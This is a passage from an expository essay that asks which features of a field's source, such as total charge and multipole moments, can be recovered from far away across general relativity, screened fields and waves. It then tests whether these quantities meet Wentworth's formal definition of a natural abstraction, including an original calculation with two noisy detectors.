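For a compact body, $R$ is not much larger than $Gm/c^2$, and the orbital speed satisfies $v^2 \approx Gm/r$. The ratio $R/r$ is then roughly $v^2/c^2$, so the tidal effect is of order $(v/c)^{10}$. Physicists call this the fifth post-Newtonian order, because each order adds a factor of $(v/c)^2$.

The estimate leaves open whether the nonlinear terms in Einstein's equations could reveal the body's structure sooner. Goldberger and Rothstein (2005), in *An Effective Field Theory of Gravity for Extended Objects*, answered this by replacing each body with a point particle and a list of possible corrections. The first terms in the particle's action are

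$$S = -m\int d\tau + c_1\int R\,d\tau + c_2\int R_{\mu\nu}u^\mu u^\nu\,d\tau + c_3\int E_{ij}E^{ij}\,d\tau + \dots,$$

where $\tau$ is the time on a clock carried by the particle, $u$ is its four-velocity, $R$ and $R_{\mu\nu}$ measure curvature that vanishes in empty space, and $E_{ij}$ is the tidal field of other bodies. The coefficients contain everything about the body's interior that can affect the orbit. To find them, a physicist calculates the same observable quantity for the full body and for the particle, and chooses the coefficients that make the two agree.

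Goldberger and Rothstein showed that redefining the metric removes the terms with $c_1$ and $c_2$, which would otherwise enter at order $(v/c)^6$, so they have no observable effect. The first remaining term is the tidal one, which enters at $(v/c)^{10}$, as in the Newtonian estimate. Their result is for bodies without spin and ignores absorption by black holes. If a body spins, its own quadrupole affects the orbit at a lower order in $v/c$.

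This approach does for nonlinear gravity much of what the multipole expansion does for electrostatics. The coefficients can still be large. The one for tidal deformation scales as the fifth power of the body's radius divided by $Gm/c^2$. For a neutron star that ratio is about six, and its fifth power is nearly 8,000. As Rodríguez and colleagues describe, observations of the 2017 neutron-star merger GW170817 could therefore set an upper limit of about 800 on a dimensionless measure of tidal deformability. For a black hole in general relativity, the response to a static tide is exactly zero as seen from far away, even though its horizon changes shape.

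Internal structure appears late in only some theories of gravity. *Motion in alternative theories of gravity* (2009) considers theories with an additional scalar field, which has a single value at each point. In these theories, a body's effective mass can depend on the field's value around it.

### Different interiors with the same exterior

In Newton's theory, a perfect map of the field in one small region determines the whole exterior field. Corvino and Schoen showed that this property, called unique continuation, fails for a snapshot of the gravitational field in general relativity. Given almost any snapshot of empty curved space that becomes flat far away, and a bounded region within it, they can construct another valid snapshot that is identical inside the region and exactly Kerr outside some large ball. In the version given in *Corvino-Schoen theorem and supertranslations at spatial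 infinity* (2023), the original field remains out to a radius $\rho$ and the Kerr field begins at $2\rho$.

The exterior has to match ten numbers: the energy, and three components each for the momentum, the angular momentum and the position of the centre of mass. Corvino and Schoen conclude that a bounded piece of the field determines only the part of the distant field that these quantities govern. An observer beyond $2\rho$ would learn only these ten numbers about the interior from that snapshot, because the field there is exactly Kerr.

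This does not contradict the uniqueness of the moments, which applies to fields that do not change over time. The layer between $\rho$ and $2\rho$ generally contains a changing gravitational field, which the observer would notice once its waves arrived. A similar construction works in ordinary electromagnetism, which is linear, so nonlinearity is not the main reason it is possible. At a single instant, Gauss's law is the only condition on the electric field, so any field around a charge can be joined through an empty layer to an exact inverse-square field with the same flux, and only the charge has to match.

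Alessandro Carlotto and Schoen later confined the gravitational field in a snapshot to a cone, in work included in *General Relativity and Gravitation* (2014). Space outside the cone is exactly flat, so an observer there would detect no mass, although an integral over the full sphere at infinity would give a nonzero mass.

### Chameleon fields hide most of a body's mass

Justin Khoury and Amanda Weltman proposed a field that is hard to detect near dense matter, and in *Chameleon Fields* they describe how tests in space might reveal it. There is no confirmed detection of one. In a simple version, the static field $\phi$ obeys

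$$\nabla^2\phi = \frac{dU}{d\phi} + b\rho,$$

where $b$ is the strength of its coupling to matter and $U$ is the field's own energy density. $U$ is chosen so that the field has a shorter range in denser surroundings.

Deep inside a large, dense body, the field settles at a value $\phi_c$ for which the two terms on the right cancel. Matter there contributes nothing outside, much as a cloud of ions cancels a charge in salt water. Only a shell near the surface, of thickness $\Delta R$, acts as a source. *Beyond the Cosmological Standard Model* (2014) compares the body to a conducting sphere, whose charge also sits at the surface. Outside a ball of radius $R$, at distances shorter than the field's range in the surroundings,

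$$\phi = \phi_\infty - (\phi_\infty - \phi_c)\,\frac{R}{r},$$

where $\phi_\infty$ is the value far away. The mass does not appear in this formula. If every part of the ball contributed, the last term would be $bM/4\pi r$. The actual field is weaker by a factor of about

$$\frac{3\,\Delta R}{R} = \frac{4\pi R\,(\phi_\infty-\phi_c)}{bM},$$

which is the fraction of the ball's mass in the shell. If the shell's thickness is 6% of the radius, for example, about 18% of the mass contributes.

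The value $\phi_c$ is usually much smaller than $\phi_\infty$, so a lead ball and an aluminium ball of the same size would have almost identical chameleon fields, although the lead ball has four times the mass. Eight equal balls, far apart, would together produce eight times the distant field of one, but if they were melted into a single ball with twice the radius, they would produce only twice the field. If that ball were ground into a thin enough cloud of dust, all the mass would contribute. *Thick shell regime in the chameleon two-body problem* (2019) explains that small bodies typically have no thin shell, because the field hardly changes inside them.

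*Detecting Chameleons through Casimir Force Measurements* (2007) points out that a large body can also have a thin shell in a linear theory with a fixed range. In such a theory, doubling the body's density everywhere would still double its distant field. In the chameleon case, nonlinearity removes that dependence on density.

A flux measurement cannot recover the hidden mass either. Integrating the field equation over the ball shows that the flux through its surface is $bM$ plus the integral of $dU/d\phi$ inside, and the second term cancels most of the first. An observer would need to know the field throughout the ball to separate the two terms. Spherical symmetry still reduces the exterior field to one number for given surroundings, but that number depends mainly on the ball's size.

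### Which assumption supports which result

| Assumption | What it supports | What happens in the nonlinear theories |
|---|---|---|
| A flux law | A closed surface reveals the total mass or charge, and the totals of separate parts add | AQUAL keeps both. In general relativity, the mass is exact only at infinity and does not add. Chameleon fields lose both. |
| Linearity | The fields and moments of separate parts add, and a uniform external field has no effect on a system's own field | No exact version survives in any of the three, but it is a good approximation for weak fields in general relativity. |
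| Spherical symmetry | One number describes the field outside an isolated body | All three keep it, but for a dense body with a chameleon field the number is not the mass. |
| Symmetry under changes of coordinates | Internal structure affects the orbits of compact, spinless bodies only at order $(v/c)^{10}$ | General relativity has it. An extra scalar field can make structure matter sooner. |
| Settling to equilibrium | A few numbers determine all the other moments | In general relativity, this is exact for isolated black holes and holds to about 10% for the tested moments of many neutron stars. |

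## Which of them survive when the field is short-ranged or carries waves?

The theories in the previous section lacked superposition, but it holds for both a short-ranged field, whose carrier has mass, and a field of waves. Any result that fails for these fields must therefore depend on something besides linearity.

### A charged shell in a short-ranged field

In a short-ranged field, a point charge $q$ has the Yukawa potential $kq\,e^{-\mu r}/r$, where $1/\mu$ is the range. This potential would describe electricity if the photon had a mass, and it describes the average field of a small charge in salt water, where the range is the Debye length.

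Suppose a charge $Q$ covers a shell of radius $R$ evenly, and the observer is outside, at a distance $r$ from the centre. A point on the shell at an angle $\theta$ from the observer's direction is a distance $s$ away, where $s^2 = r^2 + R^2 - 2rR\cos\theta$. The ring of points between $\theta$ and $\theta + d\theta$ holds a fraction $\tfrac{1}{2}\sin\theta\,d\theta$ of the charge, which equals $s\,ds/2rR$. The factor $s$ cancels the $1/s$ in the potential, which leaves

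$$V = \frac{kQ}{2rR}\int_{r-R}^{r+R}e^{-\mu s}\,ds = kQ\,\frac{e^{-\mu r}}{r}\,\frac{\sinh\mu R}{\mu R}.$$

From outside, the shell looks like a point charge multiplied by $\sinh(\mu R)/(\mu R)$. This factor is always greater than 1, because being closer strengthens the near side's contribution more than being farther weakens the far side's. *Hyperbolic form factors for Yukawa interactions, and applications to the Earth* (Fayet, 2026) also gives the factor for a uniform ball, $3(x\cosh x - \sinh x)/x^3$, where $x = \mu R$.

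| Radius divided by range, μR | Factor for a shell | Factor for a uniform ball |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.002 | 1.001 |
| 1 | 1.18 | 1.10 |
| 3 | 3.34 | 2.24 |
| 10 | 1,101 | 297 |

At $\mu R = 3$, a shell with charge $q$ has the same exterior field as a point charge of $3.34q$, so the total charge alone no longer determines the exterior field, even for a perfect sphere. One number still describes the exterior field of any spherical body, as it did for a chameleon field, but that number depends on both the total charge and how it is spread out.

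An observer could now distinguish a hollow shell from a solid ball of the same mass, radius and centre. At $\mu R = 3$, the shell's field would be 49% stronger. The difference comes from the series

$$\frac{\sinh\mu r}{\mu r} = 1 + \frac{\mu^2r^2}{6} + \frac{\mu^4r^4}{120} + \dots,$$

which has to be averaged over the charge. An observer who measures a field with one fixed range gets only the product of the charge and the factor. Fayet shows that the factor for all ranges together would determine the density at every depth.

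Physicists need this factor for the Earth when they search for new forces. The MICROSCOPE satellite compared how titanium and platinum fell around the Earth at a height of about 710 kilometres, and found no difference at the level of a few parts in $10^{15}$. To turn that result into a limit on a short-ranged force, physicists need to know how strongly the whole Earth would act as its source. If the range is much shorter than the Earth's radius, only the layer within about one range of the surface matters (*Projected Sensitivity of a Differential Torsion Sensor*, 2026). For longer ranges the interior matters too, but the details of its density hardly change the factor. When Fayet replaced a five-layer model of the Earth with a smooth density that has no jump at the edge of the core, the factor changed by less than 1% for every range above 100 kilometres.

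### Why distance stops removing detail

For an irregular source the change is more serious. Far away in a direction $\mathbf{n}$, the distance to a piece of charge at $\mathbf{x}'$ is approximately $r - \mathbf{n}\cdot\mathbf{x}'$. The second term hardly affects $1/r$, but in the exponential it multiplies the contribution by $e^{\mu\,\mathbf{n}\cdot\mathbf{x}'}$, however large $r$ is. The potential is therefore

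$$V \approx k\,\frac{e^{-\mu r}}{r}\int\rho(\mathbf{x}')\,e^{\mu\,\mathbf{n}\cdot\mathbf{x}'}\,d^3x'.$$

For a source of radius $a$, this holds once $r$ is much larger than both $a$ and $\mu a^2$. The integral depends on the observer's direction but not on $r$, so the angular pattern does not fade relative to the rest of the field as $r$ grows.

For two equal charges at $z = a$ and $z = -a$ with an ordinary inverse-square force, the potential at a distance of $10a$ is 1.5% larger on the line through them than at right angles to it. At $100a$ it is 0.015% larger. If the force instead has a range equal to $a$, the ratio of the two potentials approaches $\cosh 1$, so the potential along the line stays 54% larger at large distances. If the range is $a/3$, it stays ten times as large.

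The multipole terms lead to the same conclusion. In a short-ranged field, the parts of degree 0, 1 and 2 vary with distance as

$$\frac{e^{-\mu r}}{r}, \qquad \frac{e^{-\mu r}}{r}\left(1+\frac{1}{\mu r}\right), \qquad \frac{e^{-\mu r}}{r}\left(1+\frac{3}{\mu r}+\frac{3}{\mu^2r^2}\right).$$

Well within one range of the source, the last term in each bracket is the largest, and the three parts fall off as $1/r$, $1/r^2$ and $1/r^3$ as usual. Beyond that, the brackets approach 1 and the parts come to decay at the same rate. *Viscosity and Diffusion* (2011), a study of protein solutions, states this result for every degree.

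The source now looks simple when it is small compared with the range. Expanding $e^{\mu\,\mathbf{n}\cdot\mathbf{x}'}$ in powers of $\mu$ gives the total charge, then $\mu$ times the dipole, then terms of order $(\mu a)^2$ and higher. The ratio $\mu a$ replaces $a/r$, and an observer cannot reduce it by moving away. The second-order term contains all six entries of the quadrupole array. An observer can drop one of them in the Coulomb case but not with screening, as *Screened electrostatic interactions between clay platelets* notes. The extra entry measures the overall spread of the charge and changes the strength of the spherical part of the field.

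### Charged discs in salt water

Some clays consist of thin charged discs a few tens of nanometres across. In 2004, Agra, Trizac and Bocquet, in *The interplay between screening properties and colloid anisotropy*, calculated the field of such a disc in salt water. They solved the full Poisson–Boltzmann equation numerically, and found that away from the disc the solution matched the linear equation for a disc with the same potential all over its surface. The distant potential is proportional to

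$$f(\theta)\,\frac{e^{-\mu r}}{r},$$

where $\theta$ is the angle from the disc's axis and $f(0) = 1$. For a disc with a radius of ten Debye lengths (about 10 nanometres in the stronger salt solution of the earlier table), $f$ reaches 930 in the plane of the disc. For a disc smaller than one Debye length, it stays close to 1 in every direction.

The energy of two distant discs contains one factor of $f$ for each disc. With their centres a fixed distance apart, two of these discs in the same plane repel each other about 860,000 times as strongly as two that face each other. The comparison depends on which distance is held fixed, because discs in the same plane have their edges much closer together. If the gap between their nearest points is the same instead, the facing pair repels over 500 times as strongly as the pair in the same plane.

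The total charge also becomes less informative because ions crowd so closely around a highly charged disc that its distant field eventually stops growing as its charge increases. According to Agra and colleagues' formula, the disc above would never appear to have more than about 320 elementary charges to a distant observer on its axis. This limit comes from the nonlinear region next to the disc, whereas the angular pattern would exist even in a purely linear theory.

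*Screened Coulomb interactions of general macroions with nonzero particle volume* (Everts, 2020) finds that directional patterns also persist far from doughnut-shaped particles. For a thin charged ring with a radius of three Debye lengths, the paper's series gives a distant potential 4.9 times stronger in the plane of the ring than along its axis. If the particles tumble freely, a slow observer can miss such patterns, because averaging over all orientations leaves only the degree 0 part. *Viscosity and Diffusion* uses this argument, along with the nearly round shape of its proteins, to justify ignoring their orientation.

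### Waves keep the detail and lose the exponential

Now let the source oscillate at a single frequency, and let the wavenumber $w$ be $2\pi$ divided by the wavelength. Replacing $\mu^2$ with $-w^2$ turns the equation for a short-ranged field into the equation for waves of that frequency, and Fayet uses the substitution to carry results from one to the other. The distant field becomes

$$V \approx k\,\frac{e^{iwr}}{r}\int\rho(\mathbf{x}')\,e^{-iw\,\mathbf{n}\cdot\mathbf{x}'}\,d^3x'.$$

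The integral again depends only on direction, so the angular pattern survives. But $e^{iwr}$ oscillates without decaying, so the field now falls only as $1/r$ and remains measurable at great distances.

The $1/r$ follows from conservation of energy. A wave carries energy outwards through each unit of area at a rate proportional to the square of its amplitude, and the area it crosses grows as $r^2$. In empty space the total cannot change, so the amplitude must fall as $1/r$ whatever the degree of the pattern. Between a thousand kilometres and a billion kilometres from a source, a static quadrupole potential weakens by a factor of $10^{18}$, while a quadrupole wave that is already travelling freely weakens by a factor of $10^6$.

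### How many patterns can escape?

Very fine patterns have trouble leaving the source. Miller, Kuang and Miller (2025), in *Tunnelling escape of waves*, explain this with the equation for $u$, the amplitude of a degree-$l$ wave multiplied by $r$:

$$\frac{d^2u}{dr^2} = \left[\frac{l(l+1)}{r^2} - w^2\right]u.$$

Where the bracket is negative, $u$ curves back towards zero and oscillates, as a travelling wave should. Where it is positive, $u$ dies away roughly exponentially. The change happens at the escape radius,

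$$r_l = \frac{\sqrt{l(l+1)}}{w}.$$

Inside the escape radius, the crests and troughs of the pattern are so close together that their effects largely cancel. The pattern spreads out as the sphere expands, and beyond that radius whatever is left travels freely. Miller and colleagues call the first stage tunnelling because the equation has the same form as the one for a quantum particle crossing a barrier.

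A source of radius $a$ can therefore send out a pattern without tunnelling if $\sqrt{l(l+1)}$ is less than $wa$. There are $(l+1)^2$ patterns up to degree $l$, so the number that escape freely is about

$$(wa)^2.$$

For green light with a wavelength of 500 nanometres and a source one metre in radius, this number is $1.6 \times 10^{14}$ for each of light's two polarisations. For a static charge distribution of the same size, four numbers are enough to achieve an accuracy of one part in a million at a distance of one kilometre.

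The cut-off is gradual for small sources and abrupt for large ones. If the source has a radius of 2.9 wavelengths, the 323 electromagnetic patterns per polarisation up to degree 17 escape freely. A pattern of degree 22 has to tunnel out to 3.58 wavelengths, but a useful part of it may still get through. For the one-metre source, a pattern of twice the cut-off degree loses power by a factor with nearly ten million digits. Some power escapes in every pattern, but in this one it is too little for any instrument to detect.

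A telescope intercepts only a small part of the outgoing sphere. To count what it can receive, David Miller uses "communication modes", the subject of the tutorial *Waves, modes, communications and optics* (2019). The idea is to pair patterns at the source with patterns at the receiver, so that each source pattern produces only its own partner. Each pair is then an independent channel. According to *How complicated must an optical component be?* (2012), the squared strengths of all the channels have a finite sum, so only a limited number can be useful. In many optical systems the strengths are nearly equal up to a certain number and then drop sharply. Miller and colleagues recover that number from the escape radius. For each polarisation, it is

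$$N \approx \frac{A_{\text{source}}\,A_{\text{receiver}}}{\Lambda^2r^2},$$

where $\Lambda$ is the wavelength, $r$ the distance, and the areas are those of the source's disc and the receiver. Beams whose wavefronts twist like a corkscrew do not add to this number, as *Attojoule Optoelectronics for Low-Energy Information Processing and Communications* (2016) points out.

### Conserved quantities do not radiate

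A source can emit a wave only if something about it changes, and its total charge cannot change. When a charged sphere swells and shrinks, its field points along the radius by symmetry, and Gauss's law keeps the strength outside at $kQ/r^2$, so no wave leaves. A small balloon that swells and shrinks does emit a sound wave, of degree 0, because it pushes air outwards in all directions. Miller and colleagues connect this difference with why small loudspeakers work well while small antennas are difficult to build. Any electromagnetic source with a radius below 0.225 wavelengths relies on tunnelling for every pattern it emits.

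Electromagnetic radiation therefore begins with the dipole. For a source much smaller than the wavelength, the power of this radiation is

$$P = \frac{2k}{3c^3}\left|\frac{d^2\mathbf{p}}{dt^2}\right|^2.$$

The corresponding dipole for masses is $\sum m\mathbf{x}$. Its rate of change is the total momentum, which is constant in an isolated system, so the dipole's second derivative is zero. The gravitational counterpart of a magnetic dipole is the angular momentum, which is also constant. Gravitational radiation therefore begins with the quadrupole. Two electrons passing each other at low speed also emit no dipole radiation, because they have the same charge-to-mass ratio and their electric dipole is therefore proportional to $\sum m\mathbf{x}$.

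Gravitational radiation starts at the quadrupole, so slow-moving bodies emit extremely weak gravitational waves. The Earth's orbit around the Sun produces about 200 watts of them, while the Sun emits nearly $4 \times 10^{26}$ watts of light.

The mass, momentum, angular momentum and centre of mass are also the quantities that Corvino and Schoen had to match when they joined an arbitrary gravitational field to an exact Kerr exterior. A distant observer learns about them from the steady part of the field, and the waves reveal how the rest of the source is changing. (Strong waves carry off some mass as well, as the merger GW250114 showed, but this is a nonlinear effect.)

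### Sources that emit no waves

A source can oscillate and still have no field outside. For scalar waves, the shell's factor becomes $\sin(wR)/wR$. This is zero when the radius is half a wavelength, because the contributions from different parts of the shell then cancel in every direction. Fayet finds the same for a uniform ball whose radius is about 0.715 wavelengths. In both cases a standing wave remains trapped inside. More generally, if $\chi$ is any smooth function that vanishes outside a ball, the source

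$$\sigma = \nabla^2\chi + w^2\chi$$

emits nothing, by the same argument as for the static invisible sources.

Anthony Devaney and Emil Wolf studied electromagnetic sources of this kind in 1973. *Compensated Free and Bound Sources and Nonradiating Conditions in Classical Electrodynamics* (2026) states the exact condition in terms of the current's Fourier transform, which breaks the current down into waves in space. At wavenumber $w$, the part of the transform perpendicular to the direction of travel must be zero for every direction. *Dispersion properties of non-radiating configurations* gives an example that combines a doughnut-shaped coil with an electric dipole along its axis, adjusted so that their waves cancel. According to Castellani and Sivasubramanian's *Radiating and Non-Radiating Current Distributions in Quantum Electrodynamics*, early interest in such sources came from an attempt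 to understand why electrons do not fall into the nucleus.

At any one frequency, most of the structure inside a large source produces no radiation outside it. For green light, a ball one metre in radius contains about $3 \times 10^{20}$ cubes half a wavelength across, but only about $10^{14}$ patterns escape. As in the static case, the amount of information the exterior field can carry about the source scales with the source's surface area rather than its volume.

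Measurements at other frequencies can reveal what measurements at one frequency miss. The shell that is silent at one frequency radiates if the frequency rises by 10%, with an amplitude about 9% of a point source's. If a source keeps the same spatial profile $\rho(\mathbf{x}')$ at every frequency, an observer who measures all frequencies in all directions obtains the full Fourier transform of $\rho$ and can calculate the density at every point, which no amount of static data would allow. *Compensated Free and Bound Sources* proves a related result, that two currents must be identical if they maintain the same charge density and are both silent at every frequency.

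### One star, two observers

If a star like the Sun were as far away as the Sun's nearest neighbouring star, an observer who knew its position could learn almost nothing from its gravity except its mass, even with an ideal gravimeter (an instrument that measures gravity). But the star's light at a wavelength of 500 nanometres can carry about $8 \times 10^{31}$ patterns for each polarisation, and this number is the same for a sphere of any size around the star.

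Only a large enough telescope can form a picture of the star. For a mirror 10 metres across, the formula gives 0.3 channels, so the star is only a point of light. A mirror 18 kilometres across would have about a million channels. For comparison, a 10-metre mirror pointed at the Sun from the Earth has about 20 billion channels. Distance spreads the detail over a larger area, but a larger telescope can collect it. A larger gravimeter would not help in the same way, because the static detail is extremely weak everywhere on the sphere.

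The picture alone also doesn't give the star's mass, which the gravimeter measures. Gas absorbs light from the interior before it can escape, so a telescope shows only the star's surface.

Waves give a detailed picture of their source only if their wavelength is short compared with its size. The main oscillation of the black hole left by GW250114 had a wavelength of about 1,200 kilometres, while the hole's horizon was roughly 160 kilometres in radius. If we treat space as flat, which is crude so close to a black hole, $(wa)^2$ is about 0.7. Even the quadrupole, the lowest pattern that gravity can radiate, had to tunnel out to nearly 500 kilometres. The waves fell off as $1/r$, as light does, but they carried only a few numbers about the hole to the detectors on Earth.

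An astronomer predicting the Sun's path can still ignore the picture, because the other star's gravity would pull on the Sun with a force of about $1.7 \times 10^{17}$ newtons, while its light would push with about 100 newtons. But to predict what an 18-kilometre telescope will record, the astronomer needs to know far more than the star's mass and position.

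## Do total charge and the low moments meet the formal definition of a natural abstraction?

With perfect instruments, the complete list of multipole moments meets the formal definition exactly, but the total charge alone fails it at almost any pair of measuring points, however distant. With two noisy detectors, the total charge nearly meets the definition, but only over a limited range of distances that depends on how noisy the detectors are.

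### The Telephone Theorem

In the game of Telephone, people stand in a line and whisper a message from one to the next, and what comes out at the end is usually garbled. Wentworth used the game as a model of how information crosses large distances. Let $M_0$ be whatever an observer wants to know about, and let $M_1, M_2, \dots$ be the layers of the world between it and the observer, where each layer affects later ones only through the next. The Telephone Theorem guarantees that there are functions $f_n$ with two properties:

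$$P(M_0\mid M_n) = P(M_0\mid f_n(M_n)), \qquad f_n(M_n) - f_{n+1}(M_{n+1}) \to 0.$$

The quantity $f_n(M_n)$ contains all the information in layer $n$ about $M_0$, and its value stops changing from one layer to the next when $n$ is large.

The proof uses mutual information, written $I$, which is the average number of bits that one variable reveals about another. The mutual information between $M_0$ and $M_n$ cannot rise along the line and cannot fall below zero, so it must level off. For such a chain,

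$$I(M_0;M_n) - I(M_0;M_{n+1}) = I(M_0;M_n\mid M_{n+1}),$$

and once the left-hand side is close to zero, layer $n$ holds almost nothing about $M_0$ that layer $n+1$ lacks. Both layers then support nearly the same conclusion about $M_0$. Wentworth takes $f_n$ to be that conclusion, the probability distribution of $M_0$ given $M_n$.

*The Plan* (2025), Wentworth's yearly account of this research, summarizes the result: information that travels any significant distance must be approximately conserved. The theorem proves less than this may suggest. With Wentworth's choice of $f_n$, the first property is true by definition, and the second holds because a finite amount of information cannot keep shrinking by noticeable amounts forever. The theorem also doesn't limit how many numbers it takes to write $f_n$ down.

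Nested spheres around a source show why that matters. Let $M_0$ be the arrangement of charge, and let $M_n$ be the potential over a sphere of radius $r_n$, with empty space beyond the source. Moving to the next sphere multiplies the degree-$l$ part of the potential by $(r_n/r_{n+1})^{l+1}$. This factor is never zero, so an observer can undo the step by dividing and calculate the same moments from any sphere. Every moment is therefore conserved. The theorem is satisfied with $f_n$ equal to the complete infinite list of moments, and it gives no reason to prefer the total charge to a moment of degree 50.

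A reader raised almost this point under Wentworth's post on the theorem, saying that information can also cross a large distance in "one hop", as when someone sees a star. Wentworth replied that the light still passes through many layers and could weaken or hit something in any of them. It feels like one hop because each layer passes the information on almost perfectly, in the same form. That reply is correct, but it implies that empty space does none of the filtering that makes the game of Telephone interesting. Wentworth has since acknowledged assuming, from intuitions about physics, that conserved information would be low-dimensional in practice, and has said that this is arguably false in general. The field around a charge in empty space is a physical counterexample to that assumption.

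### Mediation, redundancy and translation

In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and David Lorell drop the line of layers and ask when two minds can translate each other's concepts. Alice and Bob make identical predictions about two observables, $X_1$ and $X_2$. Each explains the connection between the observables with a latent variable, meaning one that appears in the model but is not observed. The two latents may be completely different, so the question is when Alice can be sure that hers is a function of Bob's.

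The answer uses two conditions on a latent $\Lambda$. Mediation means that the observables are independent once $\Lambda$ is known, and redundancy means that either observable alone is enough to work $\Lambda$ out:

$$P(X_1,X_2\mid\Lambda) = P(X_1\mid\Lambda)\,P(X_2\mid\Lambda), \qquad \Lambda = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2).$$

A latent that satisfies both conditions is a natural latent. The standard example is the temperature of a gas in equilibrium. A thermometer in any small region gives nearly the same value, and the detailed motions in two well-separated regions are otherwise unrelated. Information theorists had already studied this pair of conditions. *Some new insights into information decomposition in complex systems* (2015) calls two variables "perfectly resolvable" when a common variable satisfies both.

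The main theorem is that any mediator determines any redundant variable. To prove the exact case for two observables, suppose $\Lambda$ mediates between $X_1$ and $X_2$, and $R = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2)$ is redundant. Given $\Lambda$, $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent, so $f_1(X_1)$ and $f_2(X_2)$ are too. Both equal $R$, so $R$ is independent of itself given $\Lambda$. A variable can be independent of itself only if it is constant, so $\Lambda$ determines $R$.

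If Alice's latent is natural, it is redundant, so whatever mediator Bob uses determines it. Conversely, if every mediator Bob could use determines Alice's latent, then her latent is redundant. Bob could use $X_1$ as his latent, since conditioning on $X_1$ makes the two observables independent, and he could use $X_2$ for the same reason. Alice's latent must then be a function of $X_1$ alone and also of $X_2$ alone, which is redundancy. So under these assumptions, Alice can be sure of translating her latent only if it is natural.

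Wentworth and Lorell also prove a version of the theorem that allows for errors. They measure a failure of redundancy by the entropy $H(\Lambda\mid X_i)$, the uncertainty in bits that remains about $\Lambda$ once one observable is known. In their worked example, a coin of unknown bias is flipped in two batches of 1,000. Knowing the majority result of one batch leaves, on average, only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority result of the other. By the theorem, knowing the coin's bias then leaves at most twice that uncertainty about the majority result, or about 0.12 bits.

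If the observables are the potentials over two different spheres, the complete list of moments is an exact natural latent. An observer can calculate the list from either sphere, and it determines both potentials, so no correlation between them remains once it is known. (With perfect data, two small patches would also suffice, by unique continuation.) The total charge alone satisfies redundancy but not mediation, because the two potentials also share the dipole and all higher moments. By the theorem, however, the total charge and every other moment can be computed from any latent that fully explains the correlation between the potentials.

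### Two noisy detectors

Real observers do not have perfect potentials over whole spheres. The model below is an original calculation, not a published result, and it uses the simplest case in which noise matters. Two detectors sit at the same distance $r$ from a source, in directions $\mathbf{n}_1$ and $\mathbf{n}_2$, and each reads

$$X_i = \frac{Q}{r} + \frac{\mathbf{p}\cdot\mathbf{n}_i}{r^2} + \text{noise},$$

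in units where $k = 1$. The noise is independent in the two detectors, with standard deviation $\sigma$. Before measuring, the observer expects $Q$ and the components of the dipole $\mathbf{p}$ to follow independent bell curves around zero, with standard deviations $s_Q$ for the charge and $s_p$ for each component. The model leaves out the quadrupole and higher moments.

Start without noise. Someone who knows $Q$ can subtract it, which leaves $\mathbf{p}\cdot\mathbf{n}_1$ and $\mathbf{p}\cdot\mathbf{n}_2$, both divided by $r^2$. Their correlation is $c$, the cosine of the angle between the two directions. Moving away shrinks both by the same factor and does not affect the correlation. According to *On Wyner's Common Information in the Gaussian Case* (2019), two bell-curve variables with correlation $\rho$ have mutual information

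$$\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}.$$

Given the total charge, the readings of two detectors 30 degrees apart still share exactly one bit of information, whether the detectors are ten units away or ten million. The total charge makes the readings independent only if the two directions are at right angles. At any other angle, it fails the mediation condition by an amount that doesn't change with distance.

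With noise, the correlation that remains once $Q$ is known becomes

$$\rho = \frac{c}{1+\sigma^2r^4/s_p^2}.$$

$\rho$ starts to drop at about $r = \sqrt{s_p/\sigma}$, where the dipole's effect on a reading is as large as the noise. Well beyond that distance, $\rho$ falls as $r^{-4}$, and the leftover mutual information, which is proportional to $\rho^2$, falls as $r^{-8}$.

Redundancy goes the other way. To estimate the charge from one reading, the observer multiplies it by $r$, which multiplies the noise too. The typical error is

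$$\sqrt{\sigma^2r^2 + s_p^2/r^2},$$

and it reaches the prior uncertainty $s_Q$ at about $r = s_Q/\sigma$. A single reading beyond that distance says little about the charge. The table uses $s_Q = s_p = 1$, $\sigma = 10^{-4}$ and detectors 30 degrees apart.

| Distance | Bits still shared once Q is known | Error in Q from one reading |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 0.15 | 0.014 |
| 300 | 8 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.030 |
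| 1,000 | 5 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.10 |
| 10,000 | 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 1.0 |
| 100,000 | 5 × 10⁻²⁵ | 10 |

The total charge is therefore an approximate natural latent at distances between $\sqrt{s_p/\sigma}$ and $s_Q/\sigma$, or 100 to 10,000 here. Closer in, the detectors still share information about the dipole. Farther out, the readings are independent because they are almost entirely noise.

Such a range exists only if $s_Q$ is larger than $\sqrt{\sigma s_p}$, which is 0.01 with these numbers. Most everyday objects are so nearly neutral that an observer may well expect less charge than that, relative to the dipole. In that case, as the source comes close enough to detect, the dipole is the first thing the detectors share information about.

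### How redundant is the charge, strictly?

A noisy reading never determines a continuous quantity exactly, so under the strict definition neither $Q$ nor anything else is redundant at any distance. *Common Information, Noise Stability, and Their Extensions* (2022) explains that if two normally distributed variables have a correlation strictly between −1 and 1, no information can be extracted identically from both.

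At a distance of 1,000 in the model, the readings have a correlation of about 0.99 and share 2.8 bits. *On Wyner's Common Information in the Gaussian Case* also gives the least information about the readings that an exact mediator can contain, a quantity called Wyner's common information:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\frac{1+|\rho|}{1-|\rho|}.$$

The smallest mediator here contains 3.8 bits. The total charge contains almost exactly this much, so no mediator could contain noticeably less. If an exact natural latent existed, the amount of information extractable from each reading, the amount shared and the amount in the smallest mediator would all be equal, but they are 0, 2.8 and 3.8 bits respectively.

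Rounding improves redundancy but worsens mediation. If Alice rounds $Q$ to the nearest half, one reading leaves about 0.5 bits of uncertainty about the rounded value. But both readings also contain information about where $Q$ lies within its interval, so they still share about 0.46 bits once the rounded value is known. Finer rounding improves mediation but worsens redundancy. Better detectors do not remove the difficulty, because the best interval size shrinks along with the error. The shortfall in bits stays about the same, though it becomes a smaller part of a larger total. Even if Bob's latent mediates perfectly, the theorem guarantees only that it determines Alice's rounded charge to within about one bit out of three. Temperature and the bias of a die, which Wentworth and Lorell discuss informally, have the same problem. For the coin, they calculate with the majority result, which has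 only two likely values.

Electric charge has an advantage over mass here because it comes in whole multiples of the electron's charge. If $Q$ in the model could only be a multiple of 0.25, then at a distance of 300, rounding one reading to the nearest allowed value would give the wrong charge about once in 30,000 times. Once the charge was known, the readings would share less than a ten-thousandth of a bit of information. Charge would then be a very good natural latent, but only with a detector that can resolve the smallest unit of charge. With ordinary instruments at large distances, charge is continuous for practical purposes.

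### A whole sphere of detectors

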